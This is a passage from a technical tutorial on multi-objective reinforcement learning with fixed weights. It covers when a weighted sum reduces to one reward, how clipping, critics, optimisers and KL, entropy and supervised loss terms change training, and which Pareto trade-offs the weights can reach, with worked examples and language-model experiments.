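# Scalarised multi-objective reinforcement learning: what fixed weights trade off and which convergence guarantees hold

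## Rewards, returns and weighted sums

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from numerical rewards that follow its actions. Many tasks have more than one reward. For example, a traffic controller should cut delays and raise throughput, and a language model should be helpful and safe. Scalarised multi-objective reinforcement learning multiplies each reward by a weight fixed in advance and trains one agent on the sum.

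### One reward

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) introduces it with a three-state example, adapted here to a delivery robot. The robot starts at a depot and chooses the main road or the back road. The parcel arrives on time with probability 0.8 by the main road and 0.2 by the back road. The robot then returns to the depot and begins again, whether the parcel was on time or late. The reward is 1 for an on-time delivery and 0 for everything else.

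The depot, "on time" and "late" are the states, and the two roads are the actions. The probabilities of moving from one state to the next make up the transition model, or dynamics, and depend only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always take the main road". The return measures how well a policy does over a long run. It is the sum of all rewards, with a reward that arrives t steps from now multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and deliveries at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, always taking the main road gives an expected return of 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …), or about 3.79. Always taking the back road gives about 0.95.

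The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return. With a single reward that adds up over time, it can ignore policies that use memory or randomness. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, restate the classical theorem that some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state.

### Several rewards

Now suppose the robot's owner also wants to save battery, and the back road is shorter. A second reward is 1 each time the robot sets out on the back road. Every step now produces a pair of rewards, and every policy has a pair of expected returns, called its return vector J. This vector is (3.79, 0) for "always main road" and (0.95, 5.26) for "always back road". Neither policy has the higher return for both rewards, so we can no longer tell from the returns alone which is best.

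They do rule some policies out. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A third road with the back road's delays and the main road's drain on the battery would earn (0.95, 0), and nobody who cares about these two objectives would take it. A policy is Pareto optimal when no other allowed policy dominates it. Grand-Clément defines Pareto optimality relative to the class of allowed policies, so a policy that is Pareto optimal among those without memory may be dominated by one with memory.

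Choosing among the Pareto optimal policies takes a further judgement, which can be expressed as a weight vector w. The vector has one non-negative weight per objective, and the weights usually sum to one. Linear scalarisation scores each policy by the weighted sum w·J = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … and seeks the policy with the highest score. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine where each objective is the expected number of kilos of one mineral. The weights are then the prices per kilo (rescaled to sum to one), and the weighted sum measures the money value of everything the mine produces. Only the ratios between weights affect the choice of policy, since doubling all the weights doubles every score. In the robot example, the back road scores higher with weights of (0.5, 0.5), 3.1 against 1.9, but the main road scores higher with (0.7, 0.3), 2.7 against 2.2.

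Most of what follows uses an even smaller problem, taken from *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models* (Wang, 2026). It has a single state and three actions, with reward vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). The actions could represent three replies to the same request, where the first is fully helpful but not at all safe, the second is fully safe but useless, and the third is fairly good on both. Each choice is a complete episode, so the reward and the return are the same. All three actions are Pareto optimal. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the first two gives an expected reward of (0.5, 0.5), which the third action dominates.

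With weights (w₁, 1 − w₁), the three actions score w₁, 1 − w₁ and 0.6. The third score is the same for every w₁ because 0.6w₁ + 0.6(1 − w₁) = 0.6. The third action beats the first when w₁ < 0.6 and the second when 1 − w₁ < 0.6, or w₁ > 0.4, so it has the highest score when w₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

| First weight w₁ | Score of (1, 0) | Score of (0, 1) | Score of (0.6, 0.6) | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
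| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | second |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | second and third tie |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | third |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | first and third tie |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | first |

The ties at 0.4 and 0.6 are breakpoints, weights at which the best policy changes. Between breakpoints, changing the weight does not change the best policy.

### The reduction to a single reward

Linear scalarisation is popular because it needs no new learning algorithm. The reason is a short piece of algebra, which both Roijers and colleagues and Grand-Clément set out. Begin with the weighted sum of expected returns, written in full, where E stands for the expected value over everything that may happen under policy π:

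w·J(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

If every objective faces the same dynamics, all of these expectations run over the same random sequence of states and actions. A weighted sum of expectations is then the expectation of the weighted sum:

= E[ Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

If every objective has the same discount, the factor γᵗ is common to all the terms at step t and comes out in front of them:

= E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

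The inner sum is a single number for each state and action. Call it the weighted reward, r_w(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(s, a). What remains is the ordinary expected return of that one reward:

= E[ Σₜ γᵗ r_w(sₜ, aₜ) ]

We can check this with the robot example. Under weights (0.7, 0.3), the weighted reward is 0.3 for setting out on the back road and 0.7 for an on-time delivery. A round trip by the back road is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.426. Each later trip counts 0.81 times as much as the one before it, so the total return is 0.426 / 0.19, or about 2.24. Weighting the two separate returns gives the same total, 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 5.26 ≈ 2.24.

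With fixed weights, the problem is what Wang calls "an ordinary single-reward learning problem". *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise says that a designer only has to combine the rewards beforehand and can then use standard algorithms. The guarantees of these algorithms also carry over, including bounds on regret, the reward an agent loses while it is still learning, but they apply to the weighted sum and not to the separate objectives. Roijers and colleagues point out that in large problems the separate returns may be easier to estimate than their sum, which can be a reason to keep the rewards separate during training.

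### Where the reduction breaks down

The algebra used a linear combination, a common discount and common dynamics. Each can fail in practice.

The Tchebycheff function is a nonlinear scalarisation that penalises a policy mainly for its largest weighted shortfall from a target. Roijers and colleagues show that adding up its scores for each step does not, in general, give the score of the total return. Suppose the target is (3, 3), the weights are (0.5, 0.5), the discount is 1, and two successive steps give rewards of (0, 3) and (3, 0). The total is (3, 3), which is exactly on target and scores 0, but scoring each step separately and adding the results gives −3.03. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026) conclude in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that, for a wide class of nonlinear objectives, no fixed reward reproduces the objective in general,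 and standard value-based methods do not apply.

Conversely, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if any single reward ranks all policies exactly as a multi-objective goal does, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. No single reward is therefore equivalent to maximising the lowest objective, following a strict order of priority, or maximising the number of thresholds met, except in degenerate cases such as when one objective is always the lowest. This result applies when the reward must reproduce the whole ranking. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, and that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, a suitable reward always exists. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter test because training in complex environments rarely reaches the optimum, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies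 correctly.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which two objectives have different discounts. Each day an agent chooses between work, which gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount of 0.9, and play, which gives 0.5 with a discount of 0.5. If the two returns are added with equal weight, working for ever gives 3.00 and playing for ever gives 1.00. The best plan is to play today and work ever after, which gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20. But the agent faces the same choice every day, so it keeps playing and ends up with 1.00, the lowest of the three totals.

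The best plan in this example requires remembering that one has already played, so no reward that depends only on the current state and action can make it optimal. Pitis generalises the example to an impossibility theorem. The theorem assumes standard axioms of rational choice, and requires that today's plan for tomorrow agree with tomorrow's preference and that the combination be indifferent wherever every objective is. The combined discount must then equal the discount of each objective. No combination can therefore meet all the requirements when the objectives' discounts differ, although the ordinary weighted sum does when they are equal.

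The agent can avoid this problem by multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's own discount after every step. After one day of play, the weights on play and work fall from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.9). Working from then on is now worth 2.70 and a second day of play only 2.68, so the agent starts working. This method adds one number per objective to the state, and the weights are no longer fixed.

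**Different dynamics.** When each objective has its own dynamics, the expectations in the first line of the derivation are over different random sequences, so they cannot be combined into one. Grand-Clément gives an example with two equally weighted worlds, two actions, A and B, and a discount of one half. In world one, A earns 1 and leaves the starting state for good, while B earns nothing and stays. In world two the roles are reversed, and B earns 4. The best policy that looks only at the current state always plays B, which earns 0 in world one and 4 in world two, for a weighted score of 2. Playing B once and then A scores 2.25, because an agent still at the start after B must be in world one, where A then earns 1, discounted to one half.

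So memory helps, because the history carries information about which world is the real one. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) notes that the value function loses its usual meaning because a state's value depends on a model the agent does not know. Finding the best policy also becomes hard. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) proves that, for episodes of three steps or more, deciding whether one policy can reach a given average reward across several models is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known and probably none exists. Even guaranteeing more than seven-eighths of the best average is NP-hard. Memory may not help in practice. In the experiments of *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, existing algorithms for policies with memory did worse than a new algorithm for policies without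 it. The difficulty disappears if the agent can observe which world it is in, because that label then becomes part of the state and a single set of dynamics covers every world.

### How the agent learns

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview, treats value-based and policy-based methods as two of the main families. Value-based methods estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. The estimates rely on the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Q-learning, the best-known value-based method, repeatedly moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the reward just received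 plus γ times the highest current estimate in the next state. The Bellman equation holds only for returns that add up over time, so these methods work only if the objectives are combined linearly, as in a weighted sum.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is a function with adjustable parameters θ, typically a neural network, that outputs a probability for each action. The agent acts, records what happened and shifts θ in the direction that raises expected return. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, write that direction as

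g = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where ∇ log π is the change in θ that makes the chosen action more likely, and A is the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. A robot that always takes the main road has a value of 3.79 at the depot, counting deliveries only. If it took the back road once and the main road ever after, it would expect 3.25, so the back road has an advantage of −0.54. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less so. Other quantities can replace A in the formula, the total reward among them, but Schulman and colleagues explain that the advantage gives nearly the least noisy estimate. The true advantage is unknown, so in practice the agent has to estimate it, often with a second network trained to predict V.

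For any fixed policy, the advantages of the weighted reward are the weighted sums of the advantages on each objective. Suppose the agent in the three-action problem picks each action a third of the time. Its average reward on the first objective is 0.53, so the advantages of the three actions are 0.47, −0.53 and 0.07. On the second objective they are −0.53, 0.47 and 0.07. Weighting the two lists equally gives −0.03, −0.03 and 0.07, so the update favours the third action. Optimal values do not combine this way. The best achievable value on each objective is 1, so their equally weighted average is also 1, but no policy scores above 0.6 on the weighted reward. The agent therefore has to combine the rewards before maximising.

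## Deciding what to add together: rewards or losses

A training program can apply the weights in three places. It can add up the weighted rewards and learn from the sum. It can compute an advantage for each objective and add up the weighted advantages. Or it can give each objective its own loss, the function whose gradient determines each update, and add up the weighted losses or their gradients. With exact policy gradients, all three methods give the same update.

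To see why, start with the gradient of the weighted sum of returns. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

∇(w·J) = Σᵢ wᵢ ∇Jᵢ

Now write each ∇Jᵢ with the policy-gradient formula, where Aᵢ is the advantage on objective i, and collect the terms:

= E[ Σₜ ( Σᵢ wᵢ Aᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The inner sum is the advantage of the weighted reward, so all three methods follow the same gradient.

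If the policy that picks each action a third of the time in the three-action problem has one parameter per action, the gradient for each parameter is the action's probability times its advantage. This gives (0.156, −0.178, 0.022) for the first objective and (−0.178, 0.156, 0.022) for the second. Their equally weighted average, (−0.011, −0.011, 0.022), is also the gradient of the summed reward.

A common complaint about adding rewards is that the total hides which criterion a completion failed. In *MOA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) train role-playing language models and describe three completions with rewards of (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Equal weights give all three the same advantage, so training reinforces the last one as much as the others even though it fails the first criterion. Adding the advantages with equal weights instead would lose the same detail. Measured against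 their average on each criterion, each completion has advantages of ⅓, ⅓ and −⅔ in some order, which add up to zero.

### Clipping, critics and optimisers

Real training programs depart from the exact gradient in ways that make the place of the weights matter. One of these is clipping, which belongs to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular policy-gradient method. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch of data, and clipping limits how far the policy moves. Let ρ be the new probability of a sampled action divided by its old probability. PPO maximises the average of

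min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2. If an action has a positive advantage and its probability has already risen by more than 20%, the gradient is zero and the action gets no further push. If its advantage is negative, the gradient still pushes the probability back down.

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proves that weighting the objectives before or after clipping gives the same gradient if ρ stays within the clipping limits or all the objectives' advantages have the same sign. Otherwise, the gradients can differ. In the paper's example, an action has advantages of +1 and −0.9, both weights are 0.5, and ρ is above the upper limit. Adding the weighted advantages before clipping gives +0.05, so clipping sets the gradient to zero. Clipping each objective separately removes the gradient only for the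 +1 advantage. This leaves a weighted advantage of −0.45, which lowers the action's probability.

The paper treats that push as a valid signal and argues that adding first destroys it. However, the action is slightly better than average under the weighted sum, so the push works against the stated goal. The paper also reports that adding first cancels up to 65% of the total size of the advantages. The same cancellation occurs in the exact gradient of the weighted sum, so this figure alone is not evidence of a fault.

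Separate clipping helped in the paper's experiments on simulated robots, which used five runs per method and measured hypervolume, the size of the region of return vectors that the discovered policies dominate. Applying the weights after clipping instead of before raised hypervolume from 1.50 to 3.76 (in units of 100,000) on the Humanoid robot. The gains were smaller on Ant, from 1.53 to 1.91, and on Hopper, from 1.23 to 1.30. A third version put each objective's advantages on a common scale but still added them before clipping. It reached 2.67 on Humanoid, so about half of the gain there came without separate clipping. These experiments trained one network to serve every possible weight vector, and hypervolume measures how well it covers the range of trade-offs, so the results don't show which method is better for a single fixed weight vector.

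Differences also come from the critic, the network that predicts values. The weighted sum of the objectives' true values equals the true value of the weighted return, but a critic's estimates need not add up this way. A critic trained on the weighted return fits an objective with weight 0.05 only as far as that objective affects the total. The critic in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* has one output per objective and minimises the unweighted average of their squared errors, so all the objectives count equally in its training. The two critics make different errors and therefore produce different advantages.

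Finally, many optimisers rescale gradients. Adam, a standard one, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. Suppose two losses have steady gradients of 10 and −0.1 for the same parameter. If the program adds the losses first, Adam receives a gradient of 9.9 and takes a full step in the direction that reduces the first loss. If each loss has its own Adam optimiser, the two steps are about equal in size and opposite in direction, so they cancel under equal weights. Normalising each reward separately, such as by dividing its advantages by their spread, has a similar effect on the weights.

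Some methods deliberately work on the gradients, for example by adapting each objective's weight to the size of its gradient. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compares five reward-level and four gradient-level methods for training small language models to solve maths problems accurately, concisely and clearly. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, one reward-level method failed to learn, and the other eight improved conciseness and clarity at the expense of accuracy. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the plain weighted sum made this trade-off. The choice of model therefore mattered more than whether a method combined rewards or gradients. Gradient-level methods may also need a separate backward pass for each objective, so weighting the rewards is the sensible default when the goal is their weighted sum.

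### The terms of a composite loss

Even a program with a single reward usually adds several quantities together. A typical objective, written here as something to maximise, is

L = L_policy − c₁ L_value + c₂ H − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + μ L_sup

The policy term is PPO's clipped expression, to which Schulman and colleagues add the value and entropy terms. L_value is the squared error of the predicted values. H is the entropy, −Σ π log π, which is highest when the policy spreads probability evenly. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π log(π/π_ref), which measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference policy, π_ref. For a language model, π_ref is usually the model before reinforcement learning. L_sup is the average log-probability that the policy gives to a set of example answers, or to ordinary text if the aim is to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

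These coefficients have different effects, although they all look like objective weights. Some change the target, meaning the policy that would be best if training went perfectly, while others change only how training approaches it.

The value coefficient c₁ changes how training proceeds but not which policy is best, because predicting returns earns no reward. Schulman and colleagues note that c₁ is irrelevant when the policy and the critic share no parameters. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large experimental study, includes this coefficient only for shared networks, where both losses affect the same layers.

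In a shared network, c₁ determines how much the value loss shapes the shared layers. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) notes that sharing lets the policy use features the critic has learned, but that the two losses can interfere. Sharing also practically forces both losses to use the same data the same number of times, although the value loss often tolerates much more reuse. If the network is too small to serve both the policy and the critic well, the compromise can also affect the final policy.

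Many language-model programs have no value term. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several completions for each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average, so it needs no critic.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

The KL coefficient β changes the target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why designers accept this: a policy that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit that reward's errors. For a one-step problem, we can work out the new target exactly. Treat a whole completion y as one action and maximise

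F(π) = Σ_y π(y) w·r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Dymetman (2026) gives a short proof in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that needs no calculus. Define the policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( w·r(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

w·r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

Putting this into F cancels the π_ref terms and leaves

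F(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so F is highest when π = π*. This best policy is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(w·r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

In the three-action problem with equal weights, the third action scores 0.6 and the other two score 0.5 each. The table shows how often the best policy picks the third action under two reference policies. The first reference policy picks each action a third of the time. The second picks the third action 1% of the time and each of the others 49.5% of the time.

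| β | Reference picks the third action 33% of the time | Reference picks it 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 2.7% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

With β = 0.1 and the even reference, the expected rewards are (0.56, 0.56). Always taking the third action earns (0.6, 0.6), so the best policy under the penalty is not Pareto optimal on the two rewards. The penalty in effect makes staying close to the reference another objective. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) shows that as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the completion with the highest reward.

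The weights and β appear in the formula only as the ratio w/β, so doubling the weights has the same effect as halving β. With β = 0.1 and the even reference, weights of (1, 1) instead of (0.5, 0.5) raise the third action's share from 58% to 79%. The overall size of the weights, which is irrelevant without a penalty, therefore matters. For example, a designer who adds a third objective and changes the weights from (½, ½) to (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) makes the first two objectives a third weaker relative to the penalty, unless β is also reduced by a third.

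The entropy coefficient c₂ changes the target in a similar way. With k possible actions and an even reference, the KL divergence equals log k − H. Dymetman points out that an entropy bonus is therefore the same as a KL penalty towards the even policy. If a program uses both terms, the best policy is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(β + c₂)) × exp( w·r(y) / (β + c₂) )

Raising c₂ makes the reference more uniform and weakens the effect of the reward. Both terms also affect the course of training, because they keep the policy varied enough to continue discovering better actions. They have a separate role in convergence proofs.

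These formulas assume a fixed reference. Another version of PPO penalises KL divergence from the policy just before each update. This penalty affects the path of training but not where it ends, because the penalty and its gradient vanish when the policy stops changing. Lu and Jiang analyse steps of this kind, each of which multiplies the current probabilities by exp(w·r/β) and rescales them. After n steps the total factor is exp(n w·r/β), so the probability of the best action approaches 1 whatever the value of β. In Schulman and colleagues' tests on seven simulated robot tasks, fixed penalty coefficients of 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 scored 0.62, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.69, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result on each task. Clipping scored up to 0.82.

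The closed form also assumes that the network can represent π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the case where it cannot and the rewards are pass or fail. With a very small β, π* keeps nearly all the reference's variety among correct answers. But the paper predicts that a network that cannot match π* will tend towards repeating a few correct answers.

### Placing the KL penalty in the reward or the loss

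Programs that train language models estimate the KL divergence from the tokens they sample. The simplest estimate is log π − log π_ref for each token. A program can subtract β times this estimate from the reward, or add the same term to the loss and differentiate it directly. The two methods have different gradients, although they look equivalent.

Changing the policy's parameters affects the average KL in two ways. It changes the KL estimate for each completion, and it changes how often each completion appears. Differentiating the loss captures only the first effect. For the simple estimate, that effect averages exactly zero, so the penalty adds noise and does nothing on average to hold the policy near the reference. Subtracting the estimate from the reward captures the second effect, which is the whole gradient for this estimate.

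Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Comedy of Estimators* by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They also tried a second estimate, q − 1 − log q, where q is π_ref/π. It has the same average as the first but usually less noise, and GRPO adds it to the loss.

| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
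|---|---|---|
| log π − log π_ref | Correct gradient, stable training | Zero average gradient, unstable at several values of β |
| q − 1 − log q | Wrong gradient, partial or complete collapse at every β | Gradient of a different divergence, stable training |

Of the two stable versions, the one with the correct gradient performed better. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on maths tests and 19% on science tests outside the training subject. For Llama, the figures were 16% and 4%. Both versions scored higher with smaller values of β. The reward came from an exact check of each answer, which left the policy less to exploit than a learned reward would, so these results do not show that β should always be small.

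Shah and colleagues found that the penalty also helps in asynchronous training, where the policy learns from completions that an older copy of itself produced. There, both stable versions of the penalty, with β = 0.005, prevented instabilities that appeared without a penalty.

### Experiments with the entropy coefficient

A fixed entropy coefficient is hard to set. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on easy school maths and on hard competition problems. Raising the coefficient improved accuracy on the hard problems and reduced it on the easy ones. At a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both and the answers became much longer.

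The usable range for the entropy coefficient can be narrow. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a coefficient of 0.005 made the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B explode by step 40, while 0.001 did not. The right value also depends on the data. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes two runs with identical settings and a coefficient of 0.001, in which entropy fell steadily on one dataset and rose steadily on the other.

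*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPO's clipping limits also affect entropy, so falling entropy does not necessarily mean that c₂ is too small. Clipping updates with a positive advantage lowers entropy, and clipping those with a negative advantage raises it. Adjusting these limits may therefore correct the entropy without changing the target. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds strong results both with and without an entropy bonus and concludes that the bonus's importance depends heavily on context.

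### Adding a supervised loss

A supervised term makes the model imitate example answers while it also learns from rewards. Its coefficient changes both the target and the path, and a small value can have a large effect. Suppose that in the three-action problem every example shows the first action, the fully helpful and unsafe reply. Give the reward a weight of 1 − μ and the supervised term a weight of μ. The second action earns less than the third and never appears in the examples, so the best policy picks the first action with some probability p and the third otherwise. It maximises

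(1 − μ)(0.5p + 0.6(1 − p)) + μ log p

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = 10μ/(1 − μ), up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 0.02, the best policy imitates the examples 20% of the time. With μ = 0.05 it does so 53% of the time, and from about μ = 0.09 it always does. The reward alone would never favour the first action. Imitation has this much effect even at small weights because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero, while the rewards differ by only 0.1.

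Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of combination in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the loss (1 − μ) L_GRPO + μ L_SFT, where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. The supervised term used 5,000 maths solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and the reinforcement term used 20,000 other problems. They compared fixed μ values of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 with a schedule that lowered μ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps.

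All the fixed values of μ led to lower rewards than the schedule. The smallest, 0.02, came closest but was not significantly better than reinforcement learning alone. The researchers suggest that a fixed μ keeps pulling the model towards two different styles of reasoning.

They then kept μ fixed and multiplied each token's supervised loss by p(1 − p), where p is the model's current probability for that token. This reduces the influence of tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1. The next table gives the test scores in per cent and the average length of the maths answers. AMC and AIME are maths competitions, and MMLU-Pro tests general reasoning.

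| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.8 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 659 |
| Reinforcement only | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 1,423 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 4,830 |
| Joint loss, falling μ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 6,081 |
| Joint loss, fixed μ, token weights | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 2,444 |

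The falling schedule did well on maths but scored lower on MMLU-Pro than reinforcement learning alone. Its answers were almost as long as DeepSeek-R1's, which averaged 6,132 tokens, so the model had copied the style of the examples as well as their reasoning. The version with token weights mostly avoided this and scored best on three of the four tests. But it is no longer a plain weighted sum of two losses, because the weight on each token changes as the model learns.

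### Typical values and signs of trouble

c₁ is often 0.5 or 1 for games and simulated robots. Schulman and colleagues used c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.01 for Atari games in 2017, and *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* used c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 0 for robots in 2026. Language-model recipes that use GRPO have no c₁. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues note that most recent recipes for training on checkable answers omit the entropy term, and where it appears, 0.001 is a common starting point for c₂.

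Values of β vary more. Zhang, Xie and colleagues leave out the KL penalty, while Shah and colleagues use settings from 0.005 to 1. The version with token weights used μ = 0.1 for the supervised term. All these values depend on the scale of the rewards and on whether the program sums or averages over tokens, so they do not transfer directly between programs.

| Term | What its coefficient changes | Signs that it is too low | Signs that it is too high |
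|---|---|---|---|
| Value (c₁) | The path, and only through shared parameters | Poor value predictions and noisy advantages | Value error falls while the reward stalls |
| Entropy (c₂) | Target and path | Entropy collapses early, answers become alike and the reward levels off | Entropy shoots up, answers grow longer and accuracy drops |
| KL to a fixed reference (β) | Target and path | The learned reward rises while answers get worse or lose variety | The policy barely moves and the reward hardly rises |
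| KL to the previous policy | The path | Large, unstable updates | Slow learning |
| Supervised or pretraining (μ) | Target and path | Results match those of reinforcement learning alone | The reward falls and answers copy the length and style of the examples |

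## Checking which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

Whether any weights will produce a particular trade-off depends on the shape of the value set, the set of all return vectors that the allowed policies can achieve. If the problem is finite and policies may randomise, suitable weights exist for every Pareto optimal trade-off. Most of these trade-offs are still hard to obtain by training, because they are optimal only at a breakpoint, where many other policies have the same weighted sum.

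### Occupancy measures

A policy's returns depend only on how often it takes each action in each state. The occupancy measure μ records this:

μ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

This is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, where an occurrence t steps from now counts as γᵗ. Multiplying each count by its reward and adding up gives the return on objective i:

Jᵢ = Σ μ(s, a) rᵢ(s, a)

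The delivery robot, for example, is at the depot at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so its discounted number of visits is 5.26 when γ = 0.9. If it takes the main road with probability x each time, its return vector is (0.95 + 2.84x, 5.26 − 5.26x). As x rises from 0 to 1, this vector moves in a straight line from the return of always taking the back road to the return of always taking the main road.

Only some sets of counts are possible. The visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there, p₀, plus the discounted arrivals:

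Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a)

where the sum on the right runs over all states s and actions a. At the depot this gives 5.26 = 1 + 0.9 × 4.74, where 4.74 is the number of discounted visits to "on time" and "late" together. Grand-Clément shows that these equations and the condition μ ≥ 0 describe the possible occupancy measures exactly. Every solution belongs to a stationary policy, meaning one that uses the same action probabilities each time it visits a state. To recover the policy, divide each count by the total for its state:

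π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σ_b μ(s, b)

The solutions of these equations and inequalities form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, such as a triangle or a cube, that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Returns are linear in μ, so the value set is also a convex polytope, and deterministic policies reach all its corners. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves this for discounted returns, and *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the value set is a convex polytope for episodes of fixed length. In the three-action problem, the value set is the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6).

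Convexity means that if two return vectors are achievable, so is every weighted average of them. Averaging the occupancy measures of the two policies gives a policy that achieves the average return, and this policy can differ from the one obtained by averaging their action probabilities. For example, if one policy visits a state nine times as often as the other, the policy for the equal-weight average follows the first policy's choice in that state 90% of the time.

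### From weights to Pareto optimal policies and back

Maximising a weighted sum with positive weights always gives a Pareto optimal policy. Suppose π has the highest weighted sum but another policy π′ dominates it. Then

w·J(π′) − w·J(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ ( Jᵢ(π′) − Jᵢ(π) ) > 0

because no term is negative and at least one is positive. So π′ has a higher weighted sum than π, which is a contradiction. This argument makes no assumption about the value set or the type of policy.

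All the weights must be positive to guarantee a Pareto-optimal policy. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, two actions have rewards (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). With weights (1, 0) these actions tie, so training may settle on the first even though the second dominates it. With a zero weight, the most we can guarantee is weak Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does better on every objective.

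The converse does need a convex value set. Let J* be a Pareto optimal return vector, and let D be the set of all vectors that exceed J* on every objective. No policy can earn a vector in D, so D and the value set do not overlap. Both are convex, and the separating hyperplane theorem then provides a flat boundary between them (a line for two objectives and a plane for three). In symbols, there are weights w, not all zero, and a number c such that

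w·v ≤ c for every v in the value set, and w·d ≥ c for every d in D

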